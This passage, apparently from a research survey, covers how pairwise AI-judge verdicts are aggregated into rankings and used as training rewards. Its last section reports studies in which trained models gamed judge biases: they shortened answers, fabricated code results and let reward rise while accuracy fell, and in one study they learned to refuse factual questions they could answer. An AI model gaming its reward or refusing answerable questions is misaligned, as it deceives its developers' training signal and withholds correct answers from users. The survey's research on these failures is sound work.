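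### Judges who share a bias

These methods cannot remove a judge's preference for longer answers. Suppose a judge's log odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in quality plus 0.5 for every extra 100 words. These judgements fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with each answer's strength equal to its quality plus 0.5 for every 100 words, so the judge's verdicts contain no sign of the bias.

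Estimating the judges' weights can make such a bias worse. Suppose three of five judges follow length and two follow accuracy, all equally strongly, and length is unrelated to accuracy. With equal weights, the fitted strengths correlate at about 0.83 with length and 0.55 with accuracy. When the weights are estimated, the three judges who follow length look reliable and the other two look random. In a rough calculation that treats all the preferences as weak, the weights of the two accurate judges fall to zero, so the ranking follows length alone.

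*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges and calculated that, because they shared errors, they provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Some newer methods include shared bias in the model. *CARE* (2026) treats judges' scores as the result of both true quality and hidden factors that affect all the judges, such as length or formality. Kohli reports that it reduces the error of combined judgements by up to 25%. *JABER* (2026) checks labels on single items and, as judgements arrive, continues to consider that the judges may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. But verdicts alone can't show which of two hidden factors is quality. In the example of the five judges, a method could detect the two groups, but it would need outside information,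 such as a few human labels, to determine which group to follow.

### Disagreement that is not error

When judges or voters want different things, there may be no single correct ranking for the weights to recover. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which two populations of voters rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of voters rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, ten groups of equal size each have a different ranking. In both, the vote between any two models splits 60 to 40 in favour of the one that comes earlier in the alphabet.

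A batch fit therefore gives both populations the same ranking, with a, b and c on top, and so would a win count. This ranking works well in the second population for a user who tries only the top three models, because every voter's favourite is among them, but in the first population those are the models that 40% of the voters like least. No method that uses only the pairwise totals can distinguish the two populations.

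Recording who cast each vote would reveal the difference, but a reliability model would treat the minority's disagreement as unreliability. If the model allows negative weights, as am-ELO does, it can fit the first population perfectly by treating the 40% as reversed judges. Their votes then count as further evidence for the majority's ranking, and a 60–40 split looks like complete agreement. A model that requires positive weights gives the minority almost no weight. Liu, Li and colleagues recommend warning or excluding voters with negative weights, which here would remove people only because they disagree with the majority.

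Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different standard, called local stability. For every k, no more than 1/k of the users should prefer some model outside the top k to every model in it. In the first population, the top three fail this standard because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, and the limit is 33%. Replacing c with f would meet it.

In simulations based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four or five models when opinions within each group were similar. Two new ranking methods passed it for lists of every length. But they choose each user's comparisons as they go and need many from each user, so a developer can't simply apply them to votes already collected.

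## Tests of aggregated rankings against correct answers and human scores

An independent ranking based on correct answers or human scores lets researchers test whether comparing items works better than scoring them one at a time, whether pooling many judgements works better than relying on one, and whether Elo-type ratings work better than win counts. Pooling has the clearest support. The evidence for comparison over scoring is mixed, partly because many studies collect far more comparisons than scores. In the most direct test of ratings against win counts, ratings fitted to all the comparisons at once performed almost the same as win rates, and Elo did worse than both.

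### Ranking models without an answer key

Remeli and Hardt tested whether an AI judge that never sees the correct answers can rank language models by accuracy. They used five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks). They removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out their answers and the judge could be swayed by style. The main judge, a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, read two models' answers to the same question and chose which was more likely to be correct. For each benchmark, they then used a batch fit to rank 10 to 27 models from between 5,000 and 115,000 judgements.

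On four of the five benchmarks, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, where the judge answers 4.9% of the questions correctly, about 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. Remeli and Hardt had left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which made the task easier. Including these models on GSM8K made the ranking only slightly worse.

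The batch fit probably caused few of the errors in Remeli and Hardt's rankings. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, used its answer key to decide 633,252 pairwise results among 29 models. A batch fit to those results had a rank correlation of 0.997 with accuracy. The errors therefore come mainly from the judge or from the change of format, since Remeli and Hardt measured accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions.

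Each judge also graded every answer separately as correct or incorrect, again without the answer key. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the two methods did about equally well with the three OpenAI judges. The results differed more on SimpleQA, whose questions most of the judges could hardly answer. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with accuracy.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Comparisons | Separate grading |
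|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

Comparisons did better than separate grades with three of the four weak judges, but they had two advantages. There were about 10,000 comparisons and only 5,500 grades. Remeli and Hardt also dropped every comparison in which a model had declined to answer, while the separate grader had to classify those replies. Phi-4 marked 77% of them as incorrect, which lowered the rank of the models that declined most often, although the accuracy ranking counted only attempted questions. The negative correlation for Phi-4's grades is therefore weak evidence that comparing works better than grading.

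### How a weak judge can rank models well

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer with probability a when exactly one of two answers is correct, and guesses otherwise. Then

P(A beats B) = 1/2 + (a − 1/2) × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B)

If a is 0.7 and model A is 10 percentage points more accurate than model B, A wins 52% of their comparisons. Over 500 questions, A would win the majority about 80% of the time. If the judge also compared both models with nine others on every question, A would finish with more wins than B about 98% of the time, provided that the judge's errors were independent. With enough questions, these small advantages produce a reliable order for any a above one half.

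The same reasoning applies to separate grading. A judge that marks 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones as correct is a poor grader, but over many questions a more accurate model will still get more "correct" marks. Gemma 3 was close to this on SimpleQA, where it accepted 91% of the attempted answers. It rejected 8% to 22% of those from the three least accurate models, but only 1% to 2% of those from the three most accurate. Pooling over many questions can therefore explain why a weak judge ranks models well with either method. Comparison can do better only if the judge's grading errors favour some models over others and the judge avoids those errors when it reads two answers side by side.

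### The effect of style

Remeli and Hardt measured the effect of style by adding terms to the batch fit for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. They also added a term for answers from the judge's own model family. These corrections improved the rankings only modestly.

This is surprising because in almost 58% of the pairs the two answers were both right or both wrong, so the judge could not choose between them by correctness. But the judge was not simply guessing on these pairs, since a ranking based on them alone put only 16% of model pairs in the wrong order.

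One reason is that some models fail to stop after answering and keep repeating themselves. Remeli and Hardt tested how such repetition affects judgements, using o3 as the judge, on 500 pairs in which correctness did not favour either answer. Adding three repetitions of the question and answer to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. Adding them to the second answer instead raised the first answer's chance to 81%. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the repetitions had no clear effect.

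The judge's preference for answers without repetition helped the ranking because less accurate models tended to repeat themselves more. That preference would not help to rank models that all stop properly, and a developer could remove the repetition without making a model more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models that developers had tuned to win comparisons. Their results also do not show that the effect of style on judges' rankings is harmless elsewhere. In tests by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, correcting for answer length brought the ranking of models much closer to human votes.

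### Ranking single papers

A ranking of models averages over hundreds of questions, so an answer that misleads the judge on one question affects only a small part of a model's record. In a ranking of individual papers or answers, a misleading feature, such as a confident abstract that makes a weak paper look strong, can affect every comparison that includes the item. Each paper or answer also tends to get far fewer judgements than a model does.

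*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* tested five ways of ranking 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The researchers chose papers from across the range of human scores and measured each ranking against the papers' average reviewer scores. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read only titles and abstracts.

| Method | Task for the judge | Rank correlation with human scores |
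|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Score one paper from 1 to 10 | 0.422 |
| Elo | Compare random pairs, 1,160 in total | 0.410 |
| Group rating | Score five papers together | 0.388 |
| Anchor rating | Score one paper, given three similar papers with known scores | 0.369 |
| Swiss tournament | Compare papers with similar records over eight rounds | 0.080 |

Direct rating and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. The difference of 0.012 had a 95% interval from −0.127 to 0.151.

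Direct rating and Elo led to very different decisions, however, when the researchers accepted every paper with a score of at least 6. Direct rating placed 97% of papers between 6 and 8, so it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. Elo rejected 66.4% of those low-scored papers. But the researchers had rescaled the Elo ratings to run from 1 to 10, which by itself moves many papers below 6.

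The researchers repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and gave each method its own cut-off, to separate the effect of how it ordered the papers from the effect of where its scores lay. They chose each cut-off so that the method rejected about as many papers as the human scores did, which was 59.5% of those not withdrawn. This changed the decisions but not the order. Agreement with the human scores, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for direct rating but only from 0.076 to 0.079 for Elo. Direct rating's lead of 0.032 had a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.058. Elo's earlier advantage had therefore come from where its scores lay, not from a better order.

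Direct rating also needed fewer calls to the judge, with three per paper compared with 12.5 for Elo. Neither method was good enough to make decisions alone, since rejecting every paper would have agreed with the human scores more often.

The researchers then gave the two methods equal budgets on the smaller set. Elo's 1,160 comparisons amount to five calls per paper, because each call covers two papers. Averaging five direct ratings raised the rank correlation for direct rating from 0.396 to 0.482, compared with 0.410 for Elo. This supports pooling, but here pooling scores worked better than pooling comparisons. Averaging did not help with the fixed cut-off of 6, because the scores were still too high.

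The test may understate how well pairwise comparisons can work. The researchers ran the Elo updates once, with K at 32 and about ten comparisons per paper, which is too few for the ratings to settle. They acknowledge that a batch fit would have been stronger, but they did not keep the individual comparison results, so they cannot run one now.

On the full set, increasing the number of comparisons per paper from 15 to 25 raised the rank correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142. The two sets of ratings correlated at just 0.811 with each other, so they still depended heavily on which pairs the judge had seen.

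The best method also changed with the judge and the standard. With GPT-oss-120B on the 232 papers, group rating reached 0.338, direct rating 0.194 and Elo 0.035. On 126 papers with citation data, the correlation with later citations was 0.308 for Elo, 0.238 for direct rating and 0.568 for human review scores.

### Ranking exam questions by difficulty

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports results more favourable to pairwise comparison. Six open-weight models judged the difficulty of 667 questions from one medical licensing exam and 528 from another. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to at least 40 comparisons per question, each made in both orders, and checked the models' rankings against real candidates' results. Comparisons did better than separate ratings in 11 of 12 tests. With the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the rank correlation on one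 exam was 0.424 for comparisons and 0.349 for separate ratings. On the other exam, the figures were 0.439 and 0.411.

But each question took about 40 calls for the comparisons and only one for the rating. With five comparisons per question, the same judge reached 0.384 on the first exam, better than a single rating, and 0.402 on the second, slightly worse. The study did not average several ratings, so it cannot show which method is better with the same number of calls.

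Most judges came within about 5% of their final correlation after 10 to 15 comparisons per question. For Gemma 3 27B, the weakest judge, raising the number of comparisons from five to 40 increased the correlation on the second exam only from 0.056 to 0.062. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of pairs but was right only slightly more often than chance. Using a stronger judge helped more than adding comparisons. On questions held back for testing, single ratings from Claude Opus 5 reached correlations of 0.443 and 0.488, about the same as the best combinations of comparisons and other signals from the open-weight models.

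### Judges as comparators

Sood (2026) argues in *From Scores to Signs* that an AI judge can tell which of two answers is better even when its scores mean little. The paper compared GPT-4.1-nano's scores for 480 responses with GPT-5's, which served as the standard. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses, and its scores correlated only weakly with GPT-5's (0.39). Yet when it scored two responses differently, the one it scored higher was better by GPT-5's standard 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that developers should estimate how often one model beats another, and use a small set of trusted labels to turn score differences into probabilities.

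This does not show that asking for comparisons gives better results, because Sood derived the comparisons from the separate scores. The 73.6% also leaves out ties. Counting each tie as half right reduces it to 64.1%, which is close to the figure of about 63% that a correlation of 0.39 between normally distributed scores would imply.

Sood's smaller test used pairs of responses to the same prompt. The judge called 23 of the 49 pairs ties and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 26 pairs compared an ordinary response with one from a version labelled "unhelpful". The judge was right on all 18 of these and on four of the other eight.

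Ties don't necessarily make a ranking unreliable if there are enough comparisons. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) added artificial ties to comparisons of five models. Even when half the results were ties, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the models' average ranking.

Comparison had a much larger advantage in a study of image editing. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven image-editing models and checked the results against human votes. Ratings from comparisons reached a rank correlation of 0.86, against 0.36 for separate scores. However, the comparisons came from Qwen3-VL 8B and the scores from GPT-4.1, so the judge differed as well as the method. With the same judge for both methods, comparisons still matched human choices on individual pairs more often than scores did.

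*RankJudge* (2026) ranked AI judges by how well they compared conversations and again by how well they scored each one separately. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.809, so being good at comparing does not guarantee being good at scoring. A developer should therefore test a judge on the kind of question it will have to answer.

The best-matched test of pairwise comparisons against scores used human experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert both scored and compared the same paintings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was still higher for comparisons when the number of judgements was equal. But comparisons alone gave no common scale across categories, so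 the researchers set one using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the paintings. Its separate scores had a rank correlation of 0.504 with the expert standard, while Elo ratings from its comparisons of every pair reached 0.638. The comparisons again used much more computation. They also had an advantage because the standard's order came from Elo ratings of the experts' comparisons.

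### Ratings against win counts on the same judgements

None of these results shows that a rating is better than a win count, because none comes from scoring the same comparisons both ways. Remeli and Hardt scored gpt-oss-20b's judgements both ways. The table converts their correlations into the number of model pairs that each method ranked in the wrong order.

| Benchmark | Pairs of models | Batch fit | Win rate | Elo |
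|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SimpleQA | 55 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| GSM8K | 351 | 26 | 25 | 48 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 78 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 595 | 52 | 54 | 82 |

The batch fit and the win rate were almost equally accurate, as the theory predicts when the judge compares every pair or draws pairs at random. Elo did worse than the win rate on every benchmark except GPQA Diamond. A likely reason is that Elo ratings depend on the order of the judgements.

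According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, a 2024 study by Liusie and colleagues found that win rates and batch Bradley–Terry fits performed almost identically when every pair was available. When only some of the pairs were available, the Bradley–Terry fits did slightly but consistently better across several AI judges.

Elo ratings have also produced better training labels than majority votes. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to score paintings from its own earlier comparisons. With labels based on Elo ratings, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.709 with the expert standard, against 0.628 with labels from majority votes. But the Elo version also gave less weight to pairs with similar scores. Without this weighting the correlation was 0.660, so more than half of the gain depended on it.

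Ratings should help most when each item has few comparisons and opponents differ in strength, but none of these studies tested ratings against win counts in that setting. The paper-review study came closest. Its Swiss tournament, scored by wins and ties, reached 0.080, compared with 0.410 for Elo. But the Elo ratings came from random pairs, so the pairing and the scoring both differed. Fitting ratings to all the Swiss results at once would have shown how much of the gap came from the scoring.

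## Ratings, win rates and votes as rewards in model training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each one and changes so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. When the rewards come from pairwise judgements, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, and a program turns each answer's results into its reward. A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then measures each reward against the rest of the group:

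advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a judge compares every pair of four answers, which win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages, so Elo points and log strengths give the same advantages. Because the schedule is balanced, replacing win rates with a batch fit can change only the relative sizes of the gaps between answers.

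These ratings usually apply to only one group of answers. After each update, the model writes new answers to other prompts, and training discards the old ones. *ArenaFlow* (2026), for example, ranks each group by a knockout tournament and assigns rewards in equal steps, from 1 for the first answer to 0 for the last.

Rewards of this kind can't show whether the model is improving. If the judge compares every pair and allows no ties, the average win rate in a group is always 50%, however good the answers are. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked progress with a separate benchmark in *Tournament-GRPO*. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation also enlarges small differences. If all eight answers are equally good, the judge's random errors still produce winners and losers, and the division turns those errors into advantages as large as real differences would produce. *ArenaRL*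 (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for answers scored separately, whose scores become more alike as a model improves. Comparing answers in pairs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Round robins and knockouts

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained judges with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to reason at length before choosing the better of two answers. It ranked larger groups of answers either by Elo ratings from a round robin or by a knockout tournament with random pairings. Either format can include a majority vote on each pair.

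To pick the best of 32 answers, a knockout needs 31 comparisons. With one vote per comparison, the 32B judge picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time, averaged over three sets of questions. Five votes per comparison raised this to 79.7% but took five times as much compute. The gain for the 7B judge was smaller, from 66.8% to 68.2%. Votes are useful in a knockout because one mistake can eliminate the best answer, while in a round robin the same mistake makes it lose only one of its 31 comparisons.

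A further test compared the two formats on mathematics problems with eight answers each. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct.

| Format | Judge calls per problem | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Elo from a round robin | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes per pair | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Elo from a round robin, eight votes per pair | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

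Elo was ahead by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, but it used four times as many calls as the knockout. The advantage may come from comparing every pair rather than from the ratings.

The 32B judge also supplied rewards for training a 7B model. Each of the eight answers in a group was compared with four others chosen at random, and Elo ratings from the 32 matches became the rewards. The model's accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, rose steadily. This shows that Elo ratings can work as rewards, but the experiment did not try win rates, so it does not show which works better. The training used no correct answers directly, but the judge had already learned from pairs with checked answers, some of them from a verified version of the question collection used to train the 7B model.

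In a knockout with random pairings, two good answers can meet early, and the loser is then ranked too low. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by seeding. They compare each answer with a reference answer, which the model writes at temperature zero, and then arrange the knockout so that the highest seed meets the lowest. For eight answers this takes about 14 comparisons, compared with 28 for a round robin, and they report nearly the same accuracy. They used the round robin itself as the standard, so the result shows that seeding loses little of the judge's information but doesn't show whether the judge is right.

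Yang and colleagues compared round-robin win rates with repeated small tournaments as rewards for training a model to write research reports. After two passes through the training data, the ten tournament versions they tried averaged 51.8 on their benchmark, ranging from 46.0 to 55.1, compared with 50.6 for win rates. More repeats should reduce random error, yet with groups of four answers the score was 53.6 with two repeats, 46.0 with three and 55.1 with eight. These swings suggest that much of the best version's lead over win rates comes from chance differences between training runs. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in both training and the benchmark, so any bias it has could raise scores in both.

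### Removing contradictory judgements

Liu and colleagues tested whether training improves when a program first removes contradictory judgements. They had five judges compare every pair in groups of four answers. The share of groups with at least one preference cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The Topological Consensus Rewards method uses a fast approximation to look for an order of the answers that contradicts as few judgements as possible. It deletes the judgements that contradict this order, then sets each answer's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Suppose a judge ranks five answers in the order A, B, C, D, E, except that it prefers E to B. B and C each win two of their four comparisons, so they tie on win rate. Deleting E's win over B gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, which agrees with the judge's preference for B over C.

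When three answers form a cycle and there are no other comparisons, the evidence for each answer is the same. Deleting one judgement to break the cycle creates an order that the evidence doesn't support, while counting wins correctly gives a tie.

The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each score after training is an average over five runs, given with the standard deviation between runs.

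| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Separate scores | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
| Contradictions removed | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

Elo did slightly better than win rates with one model and slightly worse with the other, but both differences are within the variation between runs. The theorem on uniform pairing predicts this near-tie, because the judge compared every pair and the Elo version repeated its updates until the ratings settled. Liu and colleagues also trained the 14B model with rewards from a batch fit, and it scored 51.5, almost exactly the same as with win rates.

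The evidence that removing contradictions helps is modest. By a rough calculation, the new method's lead over win rates is about twice the standard error for the 14B model and about equal to it for the 8B model. Deleting judgements at random to break the cycles gave 51.6, no better than leaving the cycles in. In another experiment with the same 14B model and judge prompt, win rates, Elo and the new method all scored about a point lower than in the table, a shift larger than the difference between Elo and win rates.

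Cycles also reveal only a small part of a judge's errors. With that prompt, the training judge was wrong on about 14% of the pairs with known answers in which it named a winner, and 6.7% of its groups had cycles. If errors at that rate were independent, roughly a fifth or more of the groups would have had cycles, even allowing for ties. Most of the errors therefore seem to fit a consistent order, and removing cycles can't correct those. The least accurate of the four prompts tested produced the fewest cycles, at 2.3%, partly because cautious prompts produce more ties.

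### Opponents chosen as answers arrive

A program can often check answers in mathematics, but its rewards are not useful when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong. All the rewards then equal the group's average, so all the advantages are zero. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sends only these groups to an AI judge, which compares the reasoning in the answers.

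The faster version takes at most 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 in a round robin, because it compares each new answer, as soon as the model finishes it, with only the best, median and worst answers so far. But win rates then depend on the order in which answers arrive. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes. If the second-best answer arrives first and the best arrives last, the second-best meets all seven others and wins six times, or 86%. If it arrives last, it meets only three answers and wins twice, or 67%. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a batch fit with a penalty for extreme strengths.

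They trained an 8B model with each kind of reward and averaged its scores over six tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Reward from the judge | Groups sent to the judge | Judge calls per group sent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (checked answers only) | None | 0 | 46.3 |
| Separate scores | All | 8 | 47.3 |
| Round-robin win rate | All | 28 | 51.6 |
| Separate scores | 47% | 8 | 51.3 |
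| Round-robin win rate | 45% | 28 | 53.5 |
| Batch fit, opponents chosen on arrival | 43% | At most 18 | 53.9 |

Most of the improvement came from using groups that would otherwise have gone unused. Giving those groups separate scores raised the average by 5.0 points, replacing the scores with comparisons added 2.2, and the new schedule with the batch fit added 0.4. The batch fit and schedule did better than round-robin win rates on four tests and worse on two, with differences of up to 4.4 points, so their average lead of 0.4 may be due to chance.

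The experiment changed the schedule and the scoring together, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the batch fit alone. Training with win rates from the same 18 comparisons would show how much the correction for opponents matters. The result still supports using the faster schedule, which reached about the same score with a third fewer comparisons per group. Zhou and colleagues also tried two other judges, and both gave clear gains over training on checked answers alone.

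### Ratings that last through training

Persistent ratings make more sense for models than for answers, because a model remains in use after each update. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), Zhao, Zhen and colleagues trained a 7B model against three opponent models. The trained model started with a rating of 1350, and the opponents had ratings of 1400, 1700 and 2000, based on their size and estimated ability. K was 32. The system chose an opponent for each prompt with probability proportional to

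e^(−rating gap / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how strongly it favours opponents with similar ratings. At the start, a T of 200 gives the closest opponent a 78% chance. A T of 20 makes that choice almost certain, while a T of 2000 makes the choice nearly even.

The ratings are used only to select opponents. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the judge prefers it to the opponent's answer and 0 if not. The judge compares all the answers to one prompt with the same opponent's answer, so their rewards need no correction for opponent strength. A closely rated opponent is useful because if the opponent is much too weak or too strong, every answer wins or every answer loses, and all the advantages are zero.

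After 500 training steps, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 33.4% to 51.2%, the same as when it trained only against the opponent rated 1700. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 33.6% to 38.0%. Longer answers probably explain much of the difference, although the system gave no reward to any answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's. On another test, MT-Bench, the model's score rose from 7.84 to 8.04 and then fell to 7.82.

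With T at 20, the trained model reached the highest final rating of the three settings, about 2400, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6% late in training. So a high rating didn't guarantee good results outside the training matches. Prolonged training against one opponent, with one judge, is a likelier cause of the decline than the one the researchers give, which is that the opponent, Qwen3-8B, became weaker. Qwen3-8B's answers couldn't have changed, because the system had stored them before training began.

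Persistent ratings can also guide changes to a model's prompts. In *Tournament of Prompts*, Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) keep an Elo rating for each prompt and create new prompts by combining and altering existing ones. New prompts start at 1000 and need many comparisons to catch up with highly rated older ones, so the system reserves some places for new prompts in each round.

### Training against a shared error

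In training, a shared error does more than misplace answers, because the model can learn to produce more of whatever the error rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

Over many updates the random errors largely cancel out, but a bias pushes the model in the same direction each time.

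Random errors mainly weaken the reward. If a checker wrongly accepts 20% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a judge's error if the error depends on some property of the model's answers, but not if it is random. With random errors, right answers still earn more reward, so the model learns in the right direction.

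Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and again reached about the same accuracy.

Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off too low. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write code followed by made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that the initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, since a checker that rarely made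 the mistake at first could still cause a collapse. The checker assessed answers one at a time, but a pairwise judge that favours such a feature would reward it in the same way.

A model can easily change the length of its answers. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a scoring model gave higher scores to short answers. The model being trained shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. By step 230, its accuracy had fallen by 32 points in total, while the reward drifted further above the true accuracy. Similarly, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small judges earned ever higher rewards from them, but their scores from a stronger judge eventually fell. The decline was less severe when the small judges reasoned before answering.

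Win rates, ratings and per-pair votes all reward length if the pairwise judge always prefers the longer answer. Asking the judge more times makes that reward more consistent, so the model may learn the bias faster. The average win rate stays at 50% throughout, so it doesn't reveal the bias.

A judge's wrong rejections can also teach a model to refuse a whole category of questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one test, a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that a Llama model gave about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. It still knew most of these answers, because it gave the right capital for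 94% of the refused questions when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

Mistakes about individual answers spread much less. When a judge wrongly rewarded particular answers, only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. To confirm that the doubt about former states caused the refusals, Yue and Vance changed only the 12 verdicts in another version of the training. The refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The problem did not show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because strict graders without this doubt produced similar figures.

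A majority vote doesn't solve this problem when the judges share the same doubt. A vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they could name before training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several judges made the reward smoother, but with long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same weakness in groups of reward models, which score answers. When all the reward models in a group favoured longer answers, the answers doubled in length.

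Correcting a known bias is difficult because the correction can be too strong. In *Unlocking the Critic*, answers became 35% shorter with no correction for length and 34% longer with the full correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing one bias can also shift the model towards another. For example, a model no longer rewarded for length may use more headings or more confident language instead. Checking only answer length would miss that change, so developers also need to test the trained model on questions with known correct answers, or use human judgements that were not part of its training.
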